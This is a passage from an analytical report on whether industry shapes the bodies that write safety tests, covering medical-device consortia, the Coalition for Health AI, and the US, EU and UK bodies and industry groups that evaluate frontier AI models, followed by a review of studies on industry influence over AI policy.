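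Some of MDIC's work affects how the FDA supervises companies. In a pilot that began in 2018, companies paid for outside appraisers to assess how well their factories were run. According to FDA's *Voluntary Medical Device Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program*, the agency considered the results and a factory's compliance record when deciding whether to waive inspections. The FDA and MDIC evaluated the pilot themselves and judged it a success. FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023) then set out a policy for the permanent programme, and RAPS's *FDA's final guidance clarifies participation in medical device Voluntary Improvement Program* notes that it does not replace inspections. An independent evaluation could have shown whether waiving inspections at good factories freed inspectors to visit bad ones or only reduced the total number of visits.

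MDIC's other products are mostly advice. Its *2020 in Review* lists a toolkit for small early trials of new devices, a report on explaining benefits and risks, and a framework for using routine health data to study diagnostic tests, none of which sets a threshold that a device has to meet.

### The investigation of 2018

*U.S. goal to be 'first' on devices worries former regulators*, an Associated Press investigation carried by WHYY in November 2018, examined Shuren's leadership of the FDA's device centre rather than MDIC. Under Shuren, annual approvals of new devices had more than tripled, while warning letters to manufacturers had fallen by roughly 80%. In 2012 the centre adopted the goal of being "first in the world" to approve important devices, which echoed industry requests. Companies' fees paid for about 35% of the centre's budget, and the previous four people in Shuren's job had all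 moved to better-paid positions in industry.

The FDA replied that the goal was part of a strategy that also included finding defective products quickly, and that it had cut the time and cost of developing devices without lowering its standard. It said it was sending fewer warning letters because it was using more inspections instead. It added that Congress requires it to take the "least burdensome" approach. According to the investigation, the agency had worked with industry lobbyists and members of Congress on the laws that impose this requirement.

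These numbers don't show that the standard fell, because approvals can also rise when companies bring more good devices to the FDA first, which was the purpose of the policy. Individual cases are more informative. In 2015 the FDA approved an obesity implant that had missed the target the agency and the company had agreed on. Patients were supposed to lose at least 10% more of their excess weight than those who received a sham treatment, but they lost 8.5% more. The FDA justified the approval partly with a survey it had paid $280,000 for, which showed that patients would accept the risks.

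MDIC works on the same idea. It says one of its projects, with the Michael J. Fox Foundation and the FDA, aims to let the preferences of people with Parkinson's disease help set the level of statistical proof a device trial needs. Studying this is defensible, since a patient with few options may reasonably accept weaker evidence. It is also convenient for companies, and former FDA officials told the Associated Press that Shuren had used patient preference to justify putting more devices on the market. The obesity survey was the FDA's own, however, so it isn't evidence that the consortium changed a decision.

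### Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative

Companies can also influence a joint body by choosing what it studies. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) was a partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the drug companies' association. The Commission contributed public money, and the companies contributed mostly in kind, such as their scientists' time.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that industry dominated IMI's research agenda, annual programmes and choice of topics. It described decision-making as a black box, found civil society missing, and complained that the scientific committee did little to correct the imbalance. The group's summary, *New reports* (2020), published in May during the Covid-19 pandemic, accused industry lobbies of keeping public-private partnerships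 from investing meaningfully in work such as preparing for epidemics.

EFPIA called the report biased and listed what more than 100 projects had produced, including 69 new drug targets. These results answer a claim that the money was wasted, but they don't show whether companies spent it on their own priorities, which was the critics' main complaint.

Regulators' decisions are better evidence of whether IMI produced good tests than either side's argument, and they are mixed. In 2018 EMA qualified a measure of physical activity for people with chronic lung disease, which combines a questionnaire with a wearable monitor and came from an IMI project called PROactive. After misconduct at a research centre, EMA withdrew its letter of support for the liver markers that another IMI project had developed. EMA examined the PROactive measure and accepted it for a stated purpose, so industry's hold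 over the agenda evidently didn't prevent useful work. Industry could still have kept other questions off the agenda, and those wouldn't appear in a record of successful projects.

Prescrire (2022), an independent French drug bulletin, relayed the more serious charge that companies had used IMI to lobby regulators and shape rules in their own favour. Supporting that charge would require naming a rule and showing how it changed. The method of setting the agenda did not change despite the criticism. According to Alzheimer Europe's *draft Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda for the Innovative Health Initiative* (2021), the Commission and a coalition of industry associations published the draft agenda for IMI's successor in 2021, though the new body was to include a wider range of partners.

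### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) was the first large American attempt to build a consortium of this kind for AI in medicine. It began in 2021 and became a non-profit in March 2024. Its members include hospitals, technology companies, start-ups and patient advocates. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* gives the fullest account of what happened to it, based on interviews with CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, and anonymous insiders.

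At the end of 2023, CHAI's leaders used an article in the medical journal JAMA to propose a national network of "assurance labs". These independent laboratories would check that an AI tool was safe, effective and fair before hospitals bought it. Anderson talked of about 30 labs across the country, so that they could test tools on different kinds of patients. The FDA lacked the staff to do this testing itself, and Biden administration officials promoted the plan in speeches.

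Micky Tripathi, who coordinated the government's health IT policy, and Troy Tazbaz of the FDA's device centre joined CHAI's board as non-voting members. Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and other founding health systems pledged $1.25 million. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also involved.

Objections came quickly. At a hearing in May 2024, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the proposed labs showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. In June, Republican lawmakers wrote to ask the FDA about its part in the plan. They supported the FDA's objectives but warned it against handing its responsibilities to organisations such as CHAI that didn't guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. The venture capital firm a16z argued that large companies and Mayo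 Clinic would control which AI products reached the market. As an investor in health start-ups, a16z had its own interest in the outcome, but the worry was reasonable because a start-up might have had to show its product to a laboratory at a medical centre that was developing a competing one.

Both officials left the board in July 2024. Tripathi said he had resigned because of his new post as the health department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved "at that level". Neither mentioned the lawmakers' letter, which had arrived the month before.

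The officials had held non-voting seats at CHAI for about four months, whereas Shuren was a director of MDIC for years. CHAI still provoked a much louder reaction, probably because its laboratories would have stood between companies and their customers, while most of MDIC's work is advice that a company can ignore.

The plan then collapsed for more practical reasons. In October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year. He later said that early in 2025 a well-funded hospital told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. CHAI concluded that hospitals wanted help monitoring the tools they already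 used more than they wanted help testing new ones. Anderson now calls the original plan a misstep.

CHAI didn't announce the change until June 2025, when Anderson also told members that the labs were "not dead". By then it had begun one project that resembled the original idea, in which the company BeeKeeperAI tests heart failure models on data from two medical schools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* credits CHAI with certifying two labs, but the national network was never built. Instead, CHAI chose several companies that help hospitals manage AI and recommended them to its members. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some of these firms share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are secret, but an organisation that vets companies should not earn more when the companies it recommends do well.

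In October 2025 the Trump administration came out against CHAI. Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the health department, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wrote in the Washington Examiner (*Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*) that CHAI had Biden appointees on its board while the department was planning outside audits of AI developers and CHAI was a leading candidate to conduct them. They refused to let any private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". O'Neill also told Politico that CHAI could become a cartel that start-ups would have to join to compete. Moura (2025) reports in *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused CHAI of trying to "build a regulatory cartel".

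Anderson answered that CHAI was neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper and had dealt with the government only when asked. The attack surprised him because CHAI had met the Trump transition team and several parts of the health department at their request. CHAI has about 3,000 members. Its slides from January 2026 show that 75% of them describe themselves as industry and that 24% of those are start-ups, so start-ups make up about 18% of the total. These figures show that small companies could join, but they don't address the critics' complaint about who led the organisation.

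The charge of capture is hard to sustain on this evidence, mainly because CHAI had no legal power and its laboratories never tested products on a scale that could have kept anyone out of the market. Its board did overlap with the government, and the officials were right to avoid that overlap if they were going to choose the auditors. But nobody has identified a testing requirement that CHAI skewed in favour of Microsoft or Mayo Clinic. Carpenter and Moss would presumably see motive and opportunity for capture here, but no proof that it happened.

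The accusations weakened CHAI. Amazon and Microsoft left afterward, though neither publicly gave the accusations as the reason, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, stepped down from the board. One executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that the accusations had made companies question whether joining such a consortium was worth the risk.

By February 2026 CHAI was presenting itself as a voice for hospitals and clinics. It said that no health-care providers had left and several had joined, including Emory and the University of Texas, and it was working with the Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor. About 1,000 people were contributing to its working groups. It had published a framework for its planned guides to using AI but not the guides, and it had just told its partner companies to stop calling themselves certified. Other organisations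 have since started certifying health AI. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are building a laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease, a smaller version of the one CHAI had planned.

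## The bodies now writing AI safety evaluations

CHAI's network of laboratories failed partly because nobody had settled who would pay for it or who the customers would be. The bodies that write tests for frontier AI models have left many similar questions open. Useful questions to ask about each body are who writes the tests, who pays, who can overrule the result, what outsiders can read, and whether a company has to pass.

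Few of these bodies bring regulators and companies together as ICH does. Mostly, governments test models with the companies' permission, and companies write standards together. The clearest exception is a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency.

| Body | Joint or not | Who writes the tests or standards | Who pays | Who has the last word | What outsiders can read |
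|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Consortium (US) | Joint | NIST, with members' input | NIST; members give time and data | The standards organisation that receives the draft | Drafts and comments |
| CAISI (US) | Government, by agreement with companies | CAISI's staff | Taxpayers | Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | Little since mid-2026 |
| White House testing framework (US) | Government, after industry feedback | Federal agencies | Taxpayers | The NSA's director, on which models it covers | No official text |
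| Frontier Model Forum | Industry alone | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Selected reports |
| MLCommons | Industry and academics | Working groups | Members and sponsors | MLCommons | Methods, grades and some test questions |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Industry alone | Undecided | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Committee JTC 21 (EU) | Loosely joint | Experts, over half from companies and consultancies | Mostly the experts' employers | European Commission | Drafts, at a late stage |
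| Code of Practice (EU) | Joint consultation | Independent chairs | EU | European Commission | Drafts and final text |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government, by agreement with companies | The institute's staff | Taxpayers | Ministers | Software and some results |

None of these bodies can legally require a company to pass one of their tests before releasing a model, though some can put companies that refuse at a disadvantage.

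### The NIST consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023. On 29 May 2026 it reorganised the consortium and renamed it the AI Consortium. More than 280 organisations had taken part, according to NIST's notice of the change. MeriTalk reports that existing members don't have to reapply but must sign an amendment accepting the new scope. FedScoop traces the change to the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and sees it as part of a trend away from safety.

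The consortium has six task groups, which cover testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, the science of measurement, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. The last group deals with some of the worst harms people fear. The groups have only just started, so it is unclear how much they will produce.

Joining NIST's consortium is free, but an organisation has to offer expertise, products, data or models, and NIST screens applicants. It accepts letters of interest at any time and expects to review them about twice a year. The barrier is much lower than the one generic drug makers faced at ICH before 2015. Taking part still requires staff, though, and a small charity probably can't spare someone for each of the six groups as a large company can. If NIST sets up groups for national security research, it will choose the participants at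 its sole discretion, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

One of the groups works on what NIST calls zero drafts, which it describes as preliminary, stakeholder-driven drafts of standards that are as thorough as possible. NIST collects views on a topic, turns them into a draft, revises it after public comment, and then submits it to a standards organisation, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains. The organisation can presumably change whatever it likes, because the draft has no authority of its own.

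The first zero draft came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. It gives guidance and templates for the documents that AI developers publish about their systems, which is useful but very different from testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

One advantage of this procedure over ICH's is that outsiders can comment before any committee of companies has agreed on the text, and NIST makes the submissions public. Someone who later suspects that a clause was changed to suit a company will be able to see at least some of what each company asked for. Nobody can do that for the nine-month animal study or the single cup angle in the hip standard. But companies' influence may become impossible to trace once the draft reaches the standards organisation, where manufacturers usually have seats and the minutes are often private.

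### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the government's AI testing office, is part of NIST but has a different job, which is to test particular companies' models. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still easier to recognise.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to agree to let the office test their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined them. The arrangement is voluntary and the office has no statutory authority, according to The Next Web. Government staff design and lead the evaluations, so this isn't a joint body. But a company that disliked the tests could presumably stop supplying models, which gives it some influence over the office.

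The office concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also lists some duties that fit poorly with testing: serving as industry's main point of contact in the government, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping ensure that the US dominates international standards. Because the office promotes the industry abroad, it has a reason not to embarrass it at home. This needn't affect test results, but it could easily affect which ones the office publishes.

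The office has published very little lately. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the office had stopped releasing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. The assessment featured on its page covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The office may have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a method for attacking computer networks that a model was able to describe, but those reasons would hardly justify withholding everything.

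Its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of what Britain gives its own institute. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Control also seems to be moving toward the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the office's staff to report informally to part of the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties might bring the office more attention and money. So little has been published that an outsider would struggle to find out who was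 right.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. A company that feared the tests would be unlikely to do this, although one that expected to pass them more easily than its competitors might. The office's weakness is also hard to blame on capture without more evidence, because a small budget and a vacant post would weaken it about as much whether or not any company wanted them.

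### A framework with no published text

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine certain frontier models before release. He had been due to sign a broader, stricter draft on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology company leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

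This change is better documented than most of those at ICH, because the two texts are only weeks apart and the industry's request is on record. It still doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test. Nobody has shown how long a competent review takes, so it isn't clear that the public lost anything when the limit fell from 90 days to 30. A three-month wait is also a heavy burden when new models arrive every few months. The government didn't explain why it first chose 90 days, so there is no stated reason to judge the change against.

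The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, consults others and then decides which models the order covers. The order gives no details of safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). It left the details to a framework that officials had to complete within 60 days.

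The White House finished its framework for testing AI models on time but declined to publish it. On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already given feedback on a draft, whereas Semafor reported that they had yet to see the details. Both could be true if the final text differed from the draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

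What outsiders know about the contents comes from leaks. According to people who described the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run.
- The government keeps the models in high-security environments and logs who has access to them.
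- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Companies should submit versions close to the ones they will release.

The exclusion of open models is strange on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Testing a model when it is nearly finished is more defensible, because the government can examine what people will actually use. But it leaves the company little time to fix a fault, and it misses whatever the company's own staff were doing with the model in the months before.

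Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact questions would let developers train their models to answer them. CiPA disclosed all its drugs and its scoring, but publishing a test doesn't change how a drug performs on it. A government could still keep the questions secret and publish which kinds of ability it tests, how it scores them and what result would cause concern. The order allows officials to classify the benchmarking process, and The Next Web reports that the threshold for coverage is classified. So a small developer that wasn't at the meeting doesn't know whether its next model will be covered. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

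Participation is formally voluntary. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes the order's statement that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But she also reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it did not specify. Companies that have seen a competitor's models restricted in this way will probably not regard the review as optional.

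This arrangement is nearly the opposite of that of ICH, which publishes its guidelines in full and lets any member's objections delay them. The White House can act within weeks and against a company's wishes, but outsiders cannot tell whether the standard it applies is rigorous or the same for each company.

### What the companies run themselves

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund and direct it. It publishes reports on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, expertise that a regulator would want from industry. Governments have no seat on it, and its members don't have to follow its advice. It therefore doesn't create a barrier to competitors, though it could if a regulator adopted one of its reports wholesale.

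MLCommons is a broader, non-profit consortium of companies and academics, best known for measuring how fast computers run AI programs. At the end of 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that puts about 12,000 hidden questions to a chatbot and counts how often the answers break the benchmark's rules on hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons. MLCommons publishes a separate set of practice questions. Developers can't tune their models to the hidden questions, so hiding them serves roughly the same purpose as holding back 16 drugs did for CiPA.

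Most of the grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference built from models already on the market. A chatbot with less than half the reference's failure rate is "very good", and anything from half to one and a half times the rate is "good". If the reference fails on 2% of questions, a chatbot that fails on 2.8% still gets a "good". This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows what rate is acceptable, but it ties the standard to what companies have already achieved. Only the top grade, for a failure rate under 0.1%, is a fixed target.

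### An authority modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes their rules and punishes violations under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published plans of their own within about five weeks. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares the three plans. All three would have independent outsiders test frontier models before release and a single body set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models. They differ on how much power the federal government should have.

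By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together to create an AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on the 15th and credited Hassabis with the idea, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

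The group is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and decide which outside auditors qualify. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of early December, they don't seem to have announced a launch.

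The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would start without government oversight, so it would copy FINRA without an equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The companies had wanted a federal role, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

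So the body may end up including only industry, partly because other companies objected to a joint one. Theories that treat an industry as a single bloc can't easily explain this. It makes more sense if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to be comfortable under a regulator they had helped design, and Meta and Nvidia did not. Each side could also have believed what it said about the dangers of AI or of regulation.

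Much of the authority's design was still undecided in late September. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources for the job. No one had set out how the authority would punish a company that broke the rules. The people being discussed for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on its list. The field is small enough that one person could plausibly advise both the government's tester and the industry's while sitting on a developer's board.

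The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round but could come under the standards later, once their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that this would create a barrier to entry. Whether it does depends on how the certificate is used. While only three companies have to meet the standard, they bear a cost that their rivals avoid. If governments, insurers or large customers began to require a certificate, companies that had no part in writing the rules would also have to follow them, much as small makers of generics had to follow the manufacturing rules in ICH's Q7.

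One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by founding one.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Its four points include internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concludes that the US will stay with self-regulation for now.

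The commitment is an agreement between a government and companies, but it sets up no body and contains no test, so an auditor would need a standard to audit against. The Standards Authority could supply one and decide who qualifies as an auditor. If it did, three of the six signatories would have written the rules by which all six are judged.

Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement before the text came out. For now, a company that broke its promise would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. Damage to those relations could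 matter a good deal, given what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI law leaves much of the detail to two other groups. One is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It drafts harmonised standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and these have the same legal effect as harmonised standards for medical devices. The European Commission requests the standards and can decline to publish their references, but it doesn't draft them, so JTC 21 is an industry–regulator consortium only in a loose sense.

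In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78 of the committee's 143 members (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, and only 9% came from civil society. The group is an advocacy organisation, but its count is simple and fits the usual makeup of standards committees. The count doesn't measure voting power, since national standards bodies vote on the final text. The consultants may also have clients of any kind, not only companies.

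Safety evaluations for frontier models fall under the second group's work, not JTC 21's. That work is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Nearly a thousand people and organisations could comment on successive drafts, and developers also had separate meetings with the chairs. Unlike ICH guidelines, the Code didn't need the companies' formal agreement before the public saw it.

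Companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, and show another way that they comply with the law. The legal duties are binding either way, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. This gives the Code more force than anything on the American list. But its safety chapter mostly specifies which dangers developers should examine, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and how carefully. Developers choose or build most of the tests themselves. A developer could therefore use a weak test without anyone having watered down the Code, if the AI Office lacked the expertise to notice.

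Britain's AI Security Institute may be the strongest public tester. It is part of the government's science department, writes its own tests, and gives away Inspect, the software it built to run them, so that outsiders can use and criticise it. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, so it can afford to hire people who might otherwise work for a frontier developer. But it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on companies' goodwill for early access. Publishing a harsh evaluation of one model might make it harder to get access to the next.

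### Bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would replace some of this voluntary cooperation with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator, or whomever it asked for help, would then presumably write the tests.

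| Proposal | What would depend on the evaluations |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could limit how fast abilities grow |

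The MONITOR Act would come closest to how the FDA treats new drugs. It would also make the regulator most dependent on having a good test ready, because a wrong result would either allow the release of a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with the problem that companies know things the regulator doesn't. An evaluator working inside a company can see results the company would never have brought to a committee, but after a few years may also come to see things as the company does.

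None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which means the second half of 2028 if Congress passed it early in 2027. By then the companies' own authority, if it opens on schedule, would have been writing standards for well over a year. A new regulator with few staff would be tempted to adopt those standards.

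## Studies of industry influence on AI evaluation

A new regulator that adopted the companies' own tests would also adopt any bias in them. Researchers have mostly studied industry's influence on AI policy in general, using interviews, news reports and public comments. One group has audited a test directly, but it was a public chatbot ranking that involved no regulator.

### Interviews with policy experts

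*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

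The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most:

| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
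| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

The last row is surprising because Wagner described this same problem at the Environmental Protection Agency. Perhaps companies had little reason to flood anyone in early 2024, when the United States had hardly any AI rules to comment on.

Setting the agenda includes deciding how to measure safety. Some experts worried that companies' own safety policies would become the default for regulation. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do, and compared this to disputing military statistics with the military. The staffer also suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend money, a motive that applies to a developer with a finished set of in-house tests.

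Most of the experts were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when it costs a billion dollars to train a model. That argument is convincing for the largest developers, but less so for a small company that adapts somebody else's model and would still have to pay for the tests.

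A few experts said that auditors might not be independent enough of the companies they assess, and that industry can afford to send more people to standards committees. One expert suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing those committees down. This is the allegation closest to capture of a test, but the paper doesn't name a company or a standard.

Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their paper as evidence that it had. The experts named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven, which makes it difficult to define the public interest that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. The number of experts who mention a channel of influence doesn't measure how often companies use it or whether it works, so the interviews are useful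 mainly for identifying which channels to investigate.

### What news stories can prove

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count instances of capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and found 249 instances. One of the mechanisms is a consortium that sets standards without including other affected groups, which is the main worry about joint bodies.

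The team picked 25 of its 100 articles at random from a separate collection of 100 stories about capture and regulation, which researchers had gathered in a private discussion group. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI law. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories from the discussion group and 3% of those from Reuters. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. A single percentage for all 100 articles therefore depends mostly on how many came from each source.

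Two people labelled each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that either of them thought had too little evidence. This is a reasonable way to reach a final list, but with so much initial disagreement, another pair of readers might well have reached a different one.

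Many of the instances also have little to do with regulators. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the largest category was ignoring or misinterpreting existing law. Breaking copyright law may deserve a large fine, but it is different from getting the law changed. An executive's complaint that regulation stifles innovation counts as an instance whether or not it influenced any official.

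News reports can provide strong evidence of particular events, such as a meeting, a donation or a former minister's new job. A reporter who obtains two drafts of a rule and the email between them could come close to proving capture. Story counts are much weaker evidence because they depend on what editors consider news. A dull committee meeting at which someone shortens a safety test would probably not be reported. In the Reuters set, the average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two around the first two summits to about three around the Paris summit of 2025. This may be because companies became more aggressive or because reporters became more interested.

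Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism affected a rule. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond their evidence. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the study documents opportunities and some deliberate acts but doesn't connect them to a shift in policy.

### Who gives agencies evidence

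If companies influence regulators by knowing more than everyone else, their public comments should cite plenty of evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. They extracted citations with a language model, checked its accuracy against hand-annotated comments, and compared groups while controlling for comment length.

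A typical comment from a business cited about four sources. Comments of the same length typically cited more than nine if they came from a university or civil society group, and nearly seven if they came from a trade association. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

Commenters often cited their own work, and businesses as a group weren't unusual in this. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made more than half of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

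Tran and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information, but the study is a weak test of that idea. Wagner's concern was the amount of material, and a comparison at equal length removes most of the advantage of writing more. The researchers also excluded attachments such as appended reports, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency would put much of its material. A company's most valuable information may also have no citation. If a developer writes that its unpublished tests found no danger, the researchers would count no sources, but the agency may have no other evidence.

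Tran and colleagues also suggest that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" because they draw on many kinds of source. That seems generous, since someone can cite forty papers that all support the same conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't look at how commenters used their citations.

They also didn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the proposals haven't led to one. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect themselves in court. Their own study therefore offers no evidence on the shift or the cause that Carpenter and Moss ask for, though it shows that businesses had no monopoly on published evidence.

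### Private tests on a public leaderboard

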